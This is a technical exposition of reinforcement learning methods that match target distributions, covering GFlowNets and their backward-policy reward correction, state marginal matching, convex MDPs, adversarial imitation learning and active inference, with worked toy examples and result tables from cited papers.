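The probability of $x$ is the sum of the probabilities of all trajectories that end in $x$. The exponential is the same for all of them, so it comes out of the sum and leaves their total backward probability. That total is one, because taking $x$ apart with the backward policy always follows exactly one of these trajectories back to the start. The probability of $x$ is therefore $\exp(r(x)/\beta)/Z$, however many trajectories lead to it.

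In the bead example, suppose the backward policy removes each bead from the mixed bag with probability ½. The last step into the mixed bag then earns log ½ = −0.693, so each of the two paths to that bag has weight ½, for a total of 1. The path to the blue bag also has weight 1, so the two bags are equally likely.

If the backward policy chooses each predecessor in proportion to the number of paths that lead to it, the product of its probabilities along any path to $x$ is $1/n(x)$. The correction then amounts to subtracting $\beta\log n(x)$ from the final reward. Deleu and colleagues credit this version to Mohammadpour and colleagues. The general form is more convenient for molecules because it doesn't require counting paths.

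The correction needs the factor β. With β = 0.5 and a correction of only $\log P_B$, each path to the mixed bag has weight ¼, and the mixed bag appears ⅓ of the time, which is too rarely instead of too often.

Tiapkin and colleagues also proved that, at β = 1, the soft value of a state in the corrected problem is the logarithm of its flow. Exponentiating the soft Bellman equations gives

$$F(s)=\sum_{s'}P_B(s|s')\,F(s'),$$

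a linear equation much like the one for desirability in KL control. *Evaluating GFlowNet from partial episodes for stable and flexible policy-based training* (2026) shows that a version of soft actor-critic reaches the same values if its training objective falls to zero in every state. *Random Policy Evaluation Uncovers Policies of Generative Flow Networks* (2024) finds a separate link that needs no entropy term, through ordinary evaluation of a random policy.

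The correction requires deterministic transitions. If adding a part could fail at random, there might be no policy that produces the target distribution. Deleu and colleagues found no agreed way to guarantee that such a policy exists when an object can be built in several ways. This rarely matters, because the designer usually sets the building rules and can make them deterministic.

### The same optimum but a different ranking

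Let $p^*$ be the corrected trajectory distribution from the proof. The trajectory identity from maximum-entropy control carries over to the corrected reward, so at β = 1 every policy has $J(\pi)=\log Z-\mathrm{KL}(p_\pi\|p^*)$, as Tiapkin and colleagues show. As with fine-tuned image generators, matching trajectories and matching finished objects have a best policy in common but can rank the others differently:

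| Policy | Chance of mixed bag | $J$ | KL over trajectories | KL over bags |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corrected optimum | 1/2 | 0.693 | 0 | 0 |
| All three paths equally likely | 2/3 | 0.637 | 0.057 | 0.057 |
| Red then blue half the time, two blues otherwise | 1/2 | 0.347 | 0.347 | 0 |

The last policy makes the two bags in exactly the right proportions, but its $J$ is lower than that of the biased policy above it. Its only error is that it never adds blue before red, whereas the fixed backward policy gives both orders equal probability.

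A backward policy that matched how the agent builds objects would close this gap, but then the reward would change whenever the agent did. Tiapkin and colleagues' reduction to reinforcement learning assumes a fixed backward policy. Still, Whitammer and colleagues found that GFlowNets with a learned backward policy converged much faster on a 64 × 64 grid, possibly because there are then many correct solutions instead of one.

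### Flow losses against corrected reinforcement learning

Deleu and colleagues proved that several GFlowNet losses are existing reinforcement learning losses written in different notation. With the corrected reward, the trajectory balance loss is proportional to the path consistency learning loss, which penalises violations of the soft Bellman equations over a whole trajectory. The detailed balance loss, which penalises violations of $F(s)P_F(s'|s)=F(s')P_B(s|s')$ at each step, corresponds in the same way to the soft Q-learning loss.

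They tested this on three tasks. In one, the agent assigned one of five values to each of six variables, in any order. In another, it inferred the structure of a Bayesian network with five variables. The matching losses performed about equally well in both. The first task would have needed no correction, because every assignment has the same number of paths (6! = 720).

The third task was to build evolutionary trees that explain biological sequences with few mutations. Here the number of paths varies between trees. Deleu and colleagues measured the correlation between reward and log-probability on 1,000 random trees from each of six datasets, where a perfect sampler would score 1:

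| Dataset | Trajectory balance | Path consistency | Detailed balance | Soft Q-learning | Soft actor-critic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DS1 | 0.78 | 0.74 | 0.91 | 0.87 | 0.60 |
| DS2 | 0.86 | 0.83 | 0.88 | 0.89 | 0.70 |
| DS3 | 0.58 | 0.61 | 0.86 | 0.85 | 0.63 |
| DS4 | 0.92 | 0.92 | 0.93 | 0.90 | 0.93 |
| DS5 | 0.97 | 0.97 | 0.96 | 0.97 | 0.96 |
| DS6 | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.96 | 0.80 |

Corresponding losses from the two fields never differ by more than 0.05, while trajectory balance and detailed balance differ by 0.28 on DS3. Whether a loss covers whole trajectories or single steps therefore mattered more than which field it came from. Every reinforcement learning run used the corrected reward, so these results do not measure how much harm the bias would have done without the correction.

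Tiapkin and colleagues trained Munchausen DQN, a variant of soft Q-learning, on the corrected reward and compared it with GFlowNet losses. On grids with high rewards near the corners and very low rewards between them, Munchausen DQN converged faster than all the GFlowNet losses when every method used the same fixed backward policy. When the GFlowNets could learn their backward policy, subtrajectory balance, a compromise between trajectory balance and detailed balance, sometimes did better than Munchausen DQN.

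They also tested the methods on generating molecules, with about $10^{16}$ possible states and rewards raised to powers from 4 to 16. Munchausen DQN matched the target better than trajectory or detailed balance and about as well as subtrajectory balance, and it found more distinct high-reward molecules than any of them. On 120-bit strings that the agent could fill in any order, its results were mostly similar to or better than theirs.

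Munchausen DQN also used a replay buffer, so the loss was not the only difference. A simplified soft Q-learning without the buffer still did well on the grids, converging faster than the full version in two dimensions but more slowly in four.

### Why the losses train differently

When strings are generated from left to right, each string can be reached by only one path, so all these methods can share one target, but their results still differ. Whitammer and colleagues generated antimicrobial peptides, which are short chains of amino acids, in this way. From 2,048 samples per method, they took the 100 with the highest reward. With trajectory balance, these had a mean reward of 0.85 and differed from each other by 18.4 edits on average. With the single-step loss, which is equivalent to soft Q-learning on such strings, the mean reward was 0.78 and the average difference was 12.6 edits.

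With single-step losses, when the agent discovers a good object, information about its reward moves back towards the start one step at a time, which *GFlowNet Foundations* (2021) notes can take many updates. Trajectory balance adjusts every step at once, but its updates are noisier. In the evolutionary-tree task, the agent received informative rewards along the way, which may be why the single-step losses did so well there.

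The gradient of the trajectory balance loss for the forward policy, averaged over the agent's own trajectories, is twice the gradient of the reverse KL to $p^*$. Training on these trajectories is therefore an ordinary policy-gradient method, with the estimate of $\log Z$ as a baseline, a number subtracted from each return to reduce noise. *Proximal Policy Optimization for Amortized Discrete Sampling* (Zykova-Myzina, Gritsaev and colleagues, 2026) replaced this single number with a learned value for each state, which greatly improved convergence.

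They then adapted PPO, a method that reuses each batch of trajectories for several updates and limits how far the policy can move. Their version matched or beat the GFlowNet losses on tasks ranging from grids to molecules. It needs a KL term with a weight of exactly 1, because the stored returns contain the old policy's entropy, while the objective uses the new policy's entropy. Without that term, training stalled further from the target when they reused each batch 16 or 32 times.

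Bengio and colleagues tried PPO in 2021 and reported poor results. Both later groups point out that this attempt lacked the backward-policy rewards. They disagree about its entropy bonus. Zykova-Myzina and colleagues write that there was none, while Tiapkin and colleagues write that its weight was below 1. In either case, the target was not $R(x)/Z$.

Dall'Antonia, Csillag and Mesquita (2026), in *Rethinking GFlowNet Training*, describe how the trajectory balance loss can fall without the agent improving. Training averages the loss only over sampled trajectories. Suppose the agent makes only mixed bags, using both orders equally, and estimates $Z$ as 1. Both sides of the balance condition then equal ½ on every trajectory it samples, so its average loss is zero, although it never makes a blue bag. If every trajectory has some probability of being sampled, this agent's average loss is no longer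 zero, but an agent can still lower its average loss by sampling trajectories with large errors less often.

Standard training avoids this by treating the sampling distribution as fixed during each update. Dall'Antonia and colleagues instead reverse the effect by adding a push towards trajectories with large errors. They apply it only to trajectories the agent takes too rarely, because it would make those taken too often even more frequent. In a simplified model, their method has the same solution as trajectory balance and behaves identically near that solution, so any gain in speed comes earlier in training. The method converged faster on standard benchmarks.

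*Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* avoids backward policies by dividing each outcome's reward by the agent's current probability of producing that outcome, which already includes every path. On a two-dimensional grid, the error in the outcome distribution was 0.003, compared with 0.028 for both GRPO, a common fine-tuning method, and FlowRL, which adapts trajectory balance to language models. In four dimensions the advantage was smaller, 0.00037 against 0.00052. The method estimates each outcome's probability from how often it occurs in a group of samples, so if every sample in the group is different, all the estimates are equal and the division has no effect.

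## Matching a distribution over states

A GFlowNet controls which objects appear at the end of a run. In exploration and imitation, what matters is where the agent spends its time along the way. Lee, Eysenbach and colleagues (2019), in *Efficient Exploration via State Marginal Matching*, start from a target distribution $p^*(s)$ over states. It might be uniform, or it might give dangerous states little probability. The agent then minimises

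$$\mathrm{KL}(\rho_\pi\|p^*)=\sum_s\rho_\pi(s)\log\frac{\rho_\pi(s)}{p^*(s)},$$

where $\rho_\pi(s)$ is the share of time that policy π spends in state $s$, whatever it does there.

### A reward that depends on the policy

Changing the sign makes the objective look like an expected reward:

$$-\mathrm{KL}(\rho_\pi\|p^*)=\sum_s\rho_\pi(s)\left[\log p^*(s)-\log\rho_\pi(s)\right].$$

The bracket is positive for states the agent visits too rarely and negative for states it visits too often. Its second term changes whenever the policy does.

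Suppose an agent chooses each day whether to spend the next day in room A or room B, and the target is 70% A and 30% B.

| Share of time in A | Reward for A | Reward for B | KL from target |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.336 | −0.511 | 0.087 |
| 0.7 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.9 | −0.251 | 1.099 | 0.116 |

An agent that splits its time evenly gets a higher reward for A. If it treated that reward as fixed and optimised it fully, it would move to A permanently, and the reward would then be higher for B. An algorithm can avoid this by treating the reward as fixed for only one small gradient step at a time, as with the KL penalty on a single choice.

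Matching a state distribution still differs in practice from penalising actions, because the agent can compute the probability of its own action but has to estimate $\rho_\pi(s)$, which depends on everything it does and on the dynamics. Lee and colleagues fit a density model $q(s)$ to the visited states and use the reward $\log p^*(s)-\log q(s)$. The average of this reward is $-\mathrm{KL}(\rho_\pi\|p^*)+\mathrm{KL}(\rho_\pi\|q)$, so a poor density model makes the agent look closer to the target than it is.

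### Expected reward plus state entropy

If the environment has its own reward $r(s)$, one can build the target from it by setting $p^*(s)=\exp(r(s)/\beta)/Z$. Substituting this into the KL gives

$$\mathbb{E}_{\rho_\pi}[r]+\beta H(\rho_\pi)=\beta\log Z-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\rho_\pi\|p^*).$$

This is the single-choice identity with visited states in place of actions. It holds for every policy, so maximising reward plus state entropy and matching $p^*$ rank all policies the same way. Replacing the entropy with a KL penalty to a reference occupancy multiplies the target by that occupancy. Penalties that keep an agent close to logged data or guard against reward hacking take this form.

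Whether the agent can reach the target depends on the dynamics and on β. Suppose the workshop machine from the first section earns 1 on every day that it is up, however fast it runs, and 0 when it is down. At β = 1 the target has it down 26.9% of the time, which the operator can achieve by running it fast on 92% of the days when it is up. At β = 2 the target has it down 37.8% of the time, but no policy keeps it down for more than 2/7 of the discounted time. The best policy then always runs the machine fast, and the machine is still down less often than the target requires. The target is out of reach for any β above about 1.09, and raising β beyond that moves the target further away without changing the best policy.

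### Random actions and evenly visited states

An entropy bonus on actions, as in soft actor-critic, can make an agent visit states very unevenly. Suppose an agent chooses between rooms A and B by pressing one of ten buttons, nine of which lead to A and one to B, and neither room gives any reward. Action entropy is highest when the agent presses all ten equally often, which puts it in A 90% of the time, whereas state entropy is highest when it presses the B button half the time. Adding nine more buttons for A raises the action-entropy agent's share of time in A to about 95%, while the state-entropy agent still divides its time evenly.

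The same thing happened when an uncorrected entropy bonus favoured objects with many building paths. Here, a KL penalty could correct it if the reference policy pressed the B button half the time, but choosing that policy requires knowing where the buttons lead.

State entropy has a similar weakness, though, because it depends on what counts as a state. Suppose room B has a screen that shows one of ten channels at random each day, and the channel is part of the state. Room B then accounts for ten of the eleven states, so an agent that maximises state entropy spends 10/11 of its time there.

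### Why no fixed reward is enough

In general, no fixed table of rewards makes the optimal policies exactly those that match the target, because expected return is linear. As the first section showed, every reward table has at least one deterministic optimal policy. That policy would also have to match the target, and for some targets no deterministic policy can.

With two rooms, a deterministic policy either ends up staying in one room or alternates between them, so its long-run share of time in A is 1, 0 or ½, never 0.7. If the reward depends only on the room, an agent that spends a share $x$ of its time in A earns $x\,r(A)+(1-x)\,r(B)$ on average. This is linear in $x$, so if one room has a higher reward, the agent should stay there. If the rewards are equal, 70/30 is optimal, but so is every other split.

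Zahavy, O'Donoghue and colleagues (2021), in *Reward is Enough for Convex MDPs*, use this argument to show that a fixed reward cannot in general replace a convex function of the occupancy, such as KL from a target or negative entropy. In a convex decision problem, the agent minimises such a function. A fixed reward does suffice in some cases. If the target for the workshop machine is to be up and down equally often, the closest policy is to always choose fast. This policy is deterministic, and a reward of 1 for being down selects it.

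### A sequence of changing rewards

The solution is to change the reward repeatedly and keep all the resulting policies. *Provably Efficient Maximum Entropy Exploration* (Hazan, Kakade and colleagues, 2018) does this with the Frank–Wolfe algorithm, a general method for optimising a smooth function over a convex set. The agent keeps a mixture of policies. In each round it estimates how often the mixture visits each state, sets the reward to the gradient of the objective at that distribution, finds a policy that is optimal for this reward, and adds that policy to the mixture with a small weight.

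In the two-room example, suppose every policy in the mixture has equal weight and the first is "always A". The mixture then spends too much time in A, so the new reward favours B and the next policy is "always B". Ten rounds produce the policies A, B, A, A, B, A, A, B, A, A. The mixture is now exactly 70/30, but each policy in it stays in one room, so the last policy on its own would be a poor match.

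Hazan and colleagues prove that the mixture comes within $\varepsilon$ of the best possible value. For a smooth objective, the number of rounds needed grows roughly as $1/\varepsilon$ and does not depend on the number of states. Entropy is not smooth, because its slope is infinite where a probability is zero, so they add a small constant inside the logarithm. The number of rounds needed then grows roughly as the number of states divided by $\varepsilon^2$. The guarantee assumes a planner that can solve each ordinary reward problem nearly optimally. They construct such a planner for small problems with unknown dynamics, but for large ones they rely on the empirical success of neural networks.

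The proof works because the entropy is concave in the occupancy, though not in the policy. Hazan and colleagues give a six-state example in which averaging two policies lowers the entropy of the states visited. They therefore average occupancies, by choosing one policy from the mixture at the start of a run and keeping it throughout. The division from the first section converts the mixture into a single policy with the same average occupancy.

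Zahavy and colleagues extend the approach to any convex objective $f$. A convex function is the upper envelope of straight lines, so minimising it is a game in which one player chooses a line and the agent chooses an occupancy. The slope of the chosen line gives an ordinary reward, so any reinforcement learning algorithm can play the agent's part. If both players learn well enough, the objective at the average occupancy over $K$ rounds is within about $1/\sqrt K$ of its minimum. Hazan and colleagues' method is the special case in which the reward comes from the gradient at the average so far and the agent solves each round's problem completely. The claim that "reward is enough" therefore holds if the reward can change between rounds, but the same paper proves that a single fixed reward is not always enough.

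The equivalence can also be read as a game among a large population whose members prefer less crowded states. *Inverse Concave-Utility Reinforcement Learning is Inverse Game Theory* (2024) connects the two formally. Suppose the target is 70% in room A and 30% in room B. Out of 100 agents, 70 can settle in A and 30 in B. The rewards in the two rooms are then equal, so no agent gains by moving, and the population matches the target without any agent acting at random.

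### One run or the average over many

If an agent draws one policy from the mixture and keeps it, each run is spent entirely in A or entirely in B, so the 70/30 split exists only in the average over runs. Mutti, De Santi and colleagues (2022) point out in *Challenging Common Assumptions in Convex Reinforcement Learning* that most work on convex objectives evaluates the average distribution, whereas in practice an agent gets a limited number of runs, perhaps only one.

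Three agents with a ten-day run show how much this can matter. All of them match the target exactly on average.

| Agent | KL of the average from target | Average KL of one run from target |
|---|---|---|
| Picks a room for the whole run, A with probability 0.7 | 0 | 0.611 |
| Picks a room afresh each day, A with probability 0.7 | 0 | 0.055 |
| Counts days and spends exactly seven in A | 0 | 0 |

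For an ordinary reward, the two ways of scoring agree, because averaging a linear function's values gives the same result as applying the function to the average. For a convex function, the average over single runs can be worse but never better. Mutti and colleagues show that the loss from optimising the wrong version is bounded by a term that shrinks as $1/\sqrt n$ with the number of runs $n$. The bound assumes that the function's steepness is limited, so plain entropy would again need smoothing.

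They also tested single runs in very small environments. In one, the agent had six steps in which to visit three states as evenly as possible. In another, it had 12 steps to imitate an expert who spent a third of the time in one state and two thirds in the other. In both, the best single-run policy was deterministic, depended on the history, and matched the target in every run. The policy that was optimal on average randomised its actions and sometimes missed the target. Keeping track of the history takes a lot of computation, because the number of possible histories grows exponentially with the length of the run.

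The right version depends on the use. An agent that collects exploration data over thousands of runs can reasonably aim for a good average, but a robot that gets one attempt can't. *Enhancing Diversity in Parallel Agents* (2025) considers several agents exploring at once, each with its own policy. It proves that a parallel version of the Frank–Wolfe method converges faster for the average objective, with a factor of $1/N$ for $N$ agents.

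### Exploration experiments

Hazan and colleagues tried their method on two simple control tasks, MountainCar and Pendulum, and on Ant, a simulated four-legged robot. In all three, state entropy rose over the rounds and exceeded that of an agent acting at random. As its mixture grew, the Ant agent also reached more distinct positions in the same amount of time, over 20 repetitions. These experiments don't test the entropy theory entirely directly, for two reasons. First, they trained on the forward KL from the uniform distribution, which gives much larger rewards for rare states. If a state should take up a tenth of the time but takes up a thousandth, the forward KL gives a reward of 100, while the logarithm of the same ratio gives 4.6. Second, they had to decide what counts as a state for Ant, and compressed its 29 measurements into seven, five of them by random projection.

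Lee and colleagues compared state marginal matching with earlier exploration methods, several of which reward an agent for reaching states it predicts badly. Such a bonus fades once the predictions are good, so it no longer shapes the final policy. They first used a small gridworld where they could compute everything exactly. One cell, a "noisy TV", had unusually random transitions. State marginal matching visited all cells evenly, while the other methods, including an action-entropy bonus, spent too much time at the noisy cell. The noise affected where the agent went next but did not add new states, so the result does not contradict the example of the screen.

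In a navigation task with several long hallways, their method reached the end of about 60% of the hallways, while soft actor-critic rarely reached more than 20%. Random actions tend to cancel out over a long hallway, so rewarding action entropy gives the agent little incentive to go to the far end.

They then moved to two robots:

- A simulated arm (Fetch) had to move a block around a table. After training, the agent had to find an unknown goal position for the block. Its success rate was 20% higher than that of the next best method, and it needed a quarter as many episodes to reach that method's level. It took 44% more computing time per step than soft actor-critic.
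- A real three-fingered hand (D'Claw) turned a knob, using policies trained in simulation. Over five training runs it turned the knob further in both directions than soft actor-critic did, and made more rotations in total. The p-values ranged from 0.001 to 0.046.

Much of the advantage seems to come from averaging over past policies. In the gridworld, an agent without this averaging oscillated between the left and right halves, just as the two-room agent would if it kept only its latest policy. On the Fetch task, state marginal matching without the averaging performed about as well as the next best method, and adding the averaging to earlier methods improved them.

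When Lee and colleagues changed the Fetch target distribution to put the block on the left half of the table more often, no method reached the target. Their method ended up about half as far from it as soft actor-critic did, and a simple count-based bonus did equally well.

Even a perfect match leaves open which target to choose. If the agent will later have to find a goal, Lee and colleagues show that a target proportional to the square root of the goal distribution is better than the goal distribution itself. Suppose the goal is in room A with probability 0.9 and in room B with probability 0.1, and the agent looks in one room per attempt. Searching the rooms in those proportions takes 2 attempts on average, and so does searching them equally often. The square roots of the probabilities are in a ratio of three to one, and searching A 75% of the time takes 1.6 attempts on average.

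### Imitation as matching an expert's occupancy

In imitation learning, the target comes from an expert's demonstrations. One approach, inverse reinforcement learning, looks for a reward under which the expert does better than any other policy, then trains an agent on that reward. Ho and Ermon (2016) showed in *Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning* that the agent ends up with exactly the expert's occupancy if both stages include an entropy bonus on actions and the reward can be any function of state and action, with no penalty on its shape.

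In the proof, the reward learner tries to make the expert's total reward as large as possible compared with the best total an agent can achieve, counting the agent's entropy bonus. The learner gains by lowering the reward for any state-action pair the agent visits more often than the expert does, and by raising it for any pair the agent visits less often. It can gain nothing more only when the agent and the expert visit every pair equally often. The entropy bonus gives the agent a unique best policy for each reward, so training on the final reward cannot lead to a different optimum.

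This single final reward does not conflict with the impossibility argument, which covers expected reward alone. With an action-entropy bonus, if the expert's policy $\pi_E$ gives every action some probability, the fixed reward $\beta\log\pi_E(a|s)$ reproduces it whatever the dynamics. The agent's total, including the bonus, is then $-\beta$ times the discounted sum of the KL divergences between its action probabilities and the expert's. This total reaches its maximum, zero, only if the agent copies the expert in every state it visits. In the two-room example with β = 1, rewards of log 0.7 for choosing A and log 0.3 for choosing B give the 70/30 split. But the formula requires knowing a policy that reaches the target, which is what state marginal matching is trying to find. The reward would also have to be minus infinity for any action the expert never takes.

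Exact matching also works badly when there are only a few demonstrations, because the agent would have to avoid every state that doesn't appear in them. Ho and Ermon therefore add a penalty on the learned reward, which loosens the match. Earlier methods restricted the reward to a weighted sum of a few chosen features, so the agent could match the expert on those features and still behave quite differently.

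### Generative adversarial imitation learning

The penalty that Ho and Ermon chose turns the problem into a contest with a classifier. The classifier $D(s,a)$ estimates the probability that a state-action pair came from the agent rather than the expert, and the agent's reward is $-\log D(s,a)$. Training alternates between improving the classifier and improving the policy. With a perfect classifier, the agent minimises

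$$D_{\mathrm{JS}}(\rho_\pi,\rho_E)-\lambda H(\pi),$$

where $\rho_\pi$ and $\rho_E$ are now occupancies of state-action pairs and $H(\pi)$ is the discounted action entropy. The Jensen–Shannon divergence $D_{\mathrm{JS}}$ adds up the KL divergences of the two occupancies from their average.

The reward again depends on the policy. If the agent spends 90% of its time in A and the expert 70%, a perfect classifier that sees only the room gives rewards of 0.575 for A and 1.386 for B. When the agent and the expert spend the same share of time in each room, the classifier can only guess, and the reward is log 2 everywhere. A positive λ moves the optimum away from the expert and towards more random behaviour. Ho and Ermon set λ to zero in all but one of their tasks, so in practice the matching came from the changing reward.

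They tested the method on nine simulated control tasks. They trained an expert on each task's true reward, recorded demonstrations of about 50 state-action pairs each, and hid the reward from the imitators. Behavioural cloning, the simplest baseline, learns to predict the expert's action from the state. The table shows average scores on the five hardest tasks with the smallest sets of demonstrations:

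| Task | Demonstrations | Cloning | Feature matching | Worst-case feature matching | Adversarial imitation | Expert |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | 4 | −494 | 734 | 1,008 | 4,516 | 4,463 |
| Hopper | 4 | 51 | 3,572 | 3,065 | 3,614 | 3,571 |
| Walker | 4 | 32 | 3,648 | 4,946 | 4,878 | 6,717 |
| Ant | 4 | 1,612 | −2,053 | −5,744 | 3,187 | 4,228 |
| Humanoid | 80 | 1,397 | 5,093 | 5,096 | 10,201 | 9,575 |

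Cloning matches the expert's actions only in states the expert visited. A small error takes the agent to a slightly unfamiliar state, where it makes a larger error. An agent that matches occupancy is penalised for time spent in unfamiliar states, which gives it a reason to return to familiar ones. With 25 demonstrations, cloning narrowed the gap considerably on HalfCheetah (3,719) and Hopper (3,384).

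On Reacher, however, in which an arm moves to a point, cloning did better. With four demonstrations it scored −11, close to the expert's −4, while adversarial imitation scored −67, worse than the −43 of a random policy. A small entropy bonus raised adversarial imitation's score to −32. Unlike cloning, adversarial imitation also needs to interact with the environment, about as much as training the expert from the true reward does. It used 25 million state-action pairs for HalfCheetah and 75 million for Humanoid.

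Zahavy and colleagues show that DIAYN, a method for discovering varied skills, uses the same objective with the opposite sign. Imitation trains a policy whose states are indistinguishable from the expert's, while DIAYN trains several policies whose states a classifier can easily tell apart. DIAYN therefore maximises a convex function, which is not a convex problem, so the convergence guarantee covers imitation but not skill discovery.

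### Later variants

A reward based on a logarithm can become extremely large where the agent or the expert hardly ever goes, which makes training unstable. Al-Hafez, Tateo and colleagues (2023), in *LS-IQ*, instead minimise the chi-squared divergence between the expert's distribution and an equal mixture of the expert's and the agent's. The implied reward is

$$r(s,a)=\frac{1}{c}\cdot\frac{\rho_E(s,a)-\rho_\pi(s,a)}{\rho_E(s,a)+\rho_\pi(s,a)},$$

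where $c$ is the weight of the penalty on the reward, and it always lies between $-1/c$ and $1/c$. With $c=1$ and the shares from the previous example, it is −0.125 for A and 0.5 for B.

They also describe the method as reinforcement learning with fixed rewards, +1 for every sample from the expert and −1 for every sample from the agent. The reward for a state-action pair can still depend on the policy, because the fixed rewards are assigned to samples and not to states. The same pair can appear in both sets, and its average reward is the fraction above, which changes as the agent visits the pair more or less often.

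When the expert's actions are not available, for example because the demonstrations are videos, *Generative Adversarial Imitation from Observation* (2018) matches how often the expert moves from one state to another. Matching transitions recovers more of the expert's behaviour than matching states alone. For example, two agents that walk round a circular track in opposite directions can spend the same time at every point, but their transitions differ.

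*Matching Multiple Experts* (2026) studies imitation in settings with several interacting agents, starting from the same objective of occupancy divergence minus weighted entropy. With other agents present, this objective has a gap, because occupancy does not capture what the imitator does in states it never visits. This is harmless while the environment stays the same, but an opponent may be able to steer the imitator into such a state and exploit whatever it does there.

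The changing-reward game also works for a distribution over a language model's answers, where many responses can lead to the same answer. *Distributional Alignment Games for Answer-Level Fine-Tuning* (2026) adds a convex function of the answer distribution to a KL penalty on whole responses. A second player proposes a distribution $q$ over answers, which gives each response a reward of $\beta\log q(\text{answer})$. For a fixed $q$, this is the single choice with a KL penalty, so the best policy multiplies each response's reference probability by $q(\text{answer})$ and rescales. The KL penalty makes this policy unique, unlike in the two-room game, where each round's policy went to one extreme and only the average matched.

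## Active inference: reaching preferred states

Active inference is a theory of behaviour from neuroscience, associated mainly with Karl Friston. It treats perception, learning and action as parts of one process, in which an agent fits a model to the world. The model represents the agent's goals as a preferred distribution over states, and the agent picks actions whose predicted outcomes match that distribution. This resembles state marginal matching, except that active inference usually scores one course of action at a time.

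Let $a$ be a plan, meaning a sequence of actions fixed in advance. Let $Q(s|a)$ be the predicted distribution of the states that follow, and $C(s)$ the preferred one. If the agent can observe the state, the plan's expected free energy is the reverse KL between them, which Da Costa, Sajid and colleagues (2020), in *Reward Maximisation through Discrete Active Inference*, split into two parts:

$$G(a)=\mathrm{KL}(Q(s|a)\|C(s))=\mathbb{E}_{Q}[-\log C(s)]-H(Q(s|a)).$$

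The first part, expected surprise, is large when the plan leads to states with low probability under the preferred distribution. The second part favours plans whose outcomes are hard to predict.

To include reward, they make $C(s)$ proportional to $\exp(R(s)/\beta)$, where $R(s)$ is the total reward of the states along the way. (Their β is the inverse of this one.) Minimising $G$ is then the same as maximising expected reward plus β times the entropy of the states, by the previous section's identity for visited states. In a deterministic environment with a known starting state, this entropy is zero for every plan, so $G$ ranks plans by reward alone at any β. With random transitions, the ranking by $G$ can differ from the ranking by expected reward.

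### A taste for unpredictable outcomes

Suppose action A leads to a state with reward 1, and action B leads to one of two other states, each with reward 0.9 and probability ½. Choosing B gives up 0.1 of reward and gains log 2 ≈ 0.693 of entropy. The agent therefore prefers B when β is above 0.1/0.693, or about 0.144.

| β | Preferred distribution | $G$ of A | $G$ of B | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
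| 1 | 0.356, 0.322, 0.322 | 1.033 | 0.440 | B |
| 0.144 | 0.500, 0.250, 0.250 | 0.693 | 0.693 | Tie |
| 0.1 | 0.576, 0.212, 0.212 | 0.551 | 0.858 | A |

The standard scheme gives each plan a probability proportional to $\exp(-G)$. At β = 1 these probabilities are 0.356 for A and 0.644 for B. An agent that sampled its action from them would reproduce the preferred distribution exactly, because A and B lead to different states and B's even split matches the target. But the scheme takes the most probable action, so it always chooses B and never reaches the state with the highest preferred probability.

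Da Costa and colleagues interpret the entropy term as keeping options open. That reading doesn't fit this example well, since B leaves the agent no further choice and the environment tosses the coin. The agent is rewarded for randomness it does not control because the preferred distribution here leaves out the environment's transition probabilities. Maximum-entropy control includes them in its target, so it does not reward this randomness.

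### When the agent maximises reward

As β goes to zero, the plan with the lowest expected free energy also has the highest expected reward. Da Costa and colleagues prove this by noting that the reward term grows as β shrinks while the entropy term stays the same. If there are $n$ possible sequences of states, the entropy lies between 0 and log $n$, so the chosen plan's expected reward is at most β log $n$ below the maximum. Because there are finitely many plans, the chosen plan reaches the maximum once β is small enough. If several plans tie for the highest expected reward, the agent chooses the one whose state sequences have the highest entropy.

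The agent has to choose a plan at a positive β before β goes to zero because, as with a single choice, the limiting target gives some outcomes zero probability. Any plan that might end in one of those outcomes would then have infinite expected free energy, and in a noisy environment that could be every plan.

For a horizon of one step, each plan is a single action, so the most probable action is the one with the lowest $G$, and in the limit it maximises reward. For longer horizons, the standard scheme sums $\exp(-G)$ over all the plans that share a first action and takes the first action with the largest total. This action may not maximise reward, as a two-step example shows.

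A traveller can take a bus, which is worth 0.6, or walk to a station. The train is equally likely to leave from either of two platforms, and a board at the station shows which one. Catching the train is worth 1 and missing it is worth 0.

| Strategy | Expected reward |
|---|---|
| Bus | 0.6 |
| Station, then platform 1 | 0.5 |
| Station, then platform 2 | 0.5 |
| Station, then whichever platform the board shows | 1 |

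The last strategy is not a fixed sequence of actions, so the standard scheme does not evaluate it. As β goes to zero, the scheme chooses the bus and loses 0.4. When β is above about 0.072, it chooses to walk to the station, but for poor reasons: the unpredictable board adds entropy, and two plans start at the station while only one starts with the bus. Once at the station, an agent that plans again after reading the board will catch the train, so the scheme's error is that it undervalues the first step.

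Da Costa and colleagues say that the standard scheme maximises reward at a horizon of one but not beyond. At longer horizons, though, it fails only if transitions are random. In a deterministic environment there is nothing to react to, so the best fixed plan earns as much as the best policy, and that plan dominates the total as β goes to zero.

### Sophisticated inference

The remedy is to score an action on the assumption that the agent will choose well afterwards, whatever happens. Friston, Da Costa and colleagues (2020), in *Sophisticated Inference*, introduced a recursive form of expected free energy that does this. With observed states it is

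$$G(a|s)=\mathrm{KL}(P(s'|s,a)\|C(s'))+\mathbb{E}_{s'}\left[\min_{a'}G(a'|s')\right],$$

where $s'$ is the next state and the second term is absent at the last step. The minimum sits inside the average, so the later action can depend on the state that actually occurs. For the traveller, and leaving out a constant common to both, the bus scores −0.6/β and the station scores −1/β − log 2. The station wins at every β, as it should.

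Da Costa and colleagues prove that this scheme maximises reward at any finite horizon as β goes to zero. The proof is by induction. At the last step the agent faces a one-step problem, which the earlier argument covers. Now suppose that its later actions already maximise reward from every state. The score of an earlier action is then its expected total reward, divided by β and with the sign reversed, minus an entropy that stays bounded. For small enough β, the agent picks the action with the highest expected reward, given the best continuation. This is backward induction, which Zermelo used in 1913 to prove that chess has optimal strategies. (One line of the printed proof subtracts the entropy where it should add it. The conclusion about reward survives, because a bounded term of either sign stops mattering, but the rule for ties needs the correct sign.)

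The theorem assumes finitely many states, actions and steps, and an agent that knows the transition probabilities and the rewards. It also applies only in the limit. For any fixed β above 0.144, the recursive scheme still chooses B over A, because planning ahead does not remove the preference for noise.

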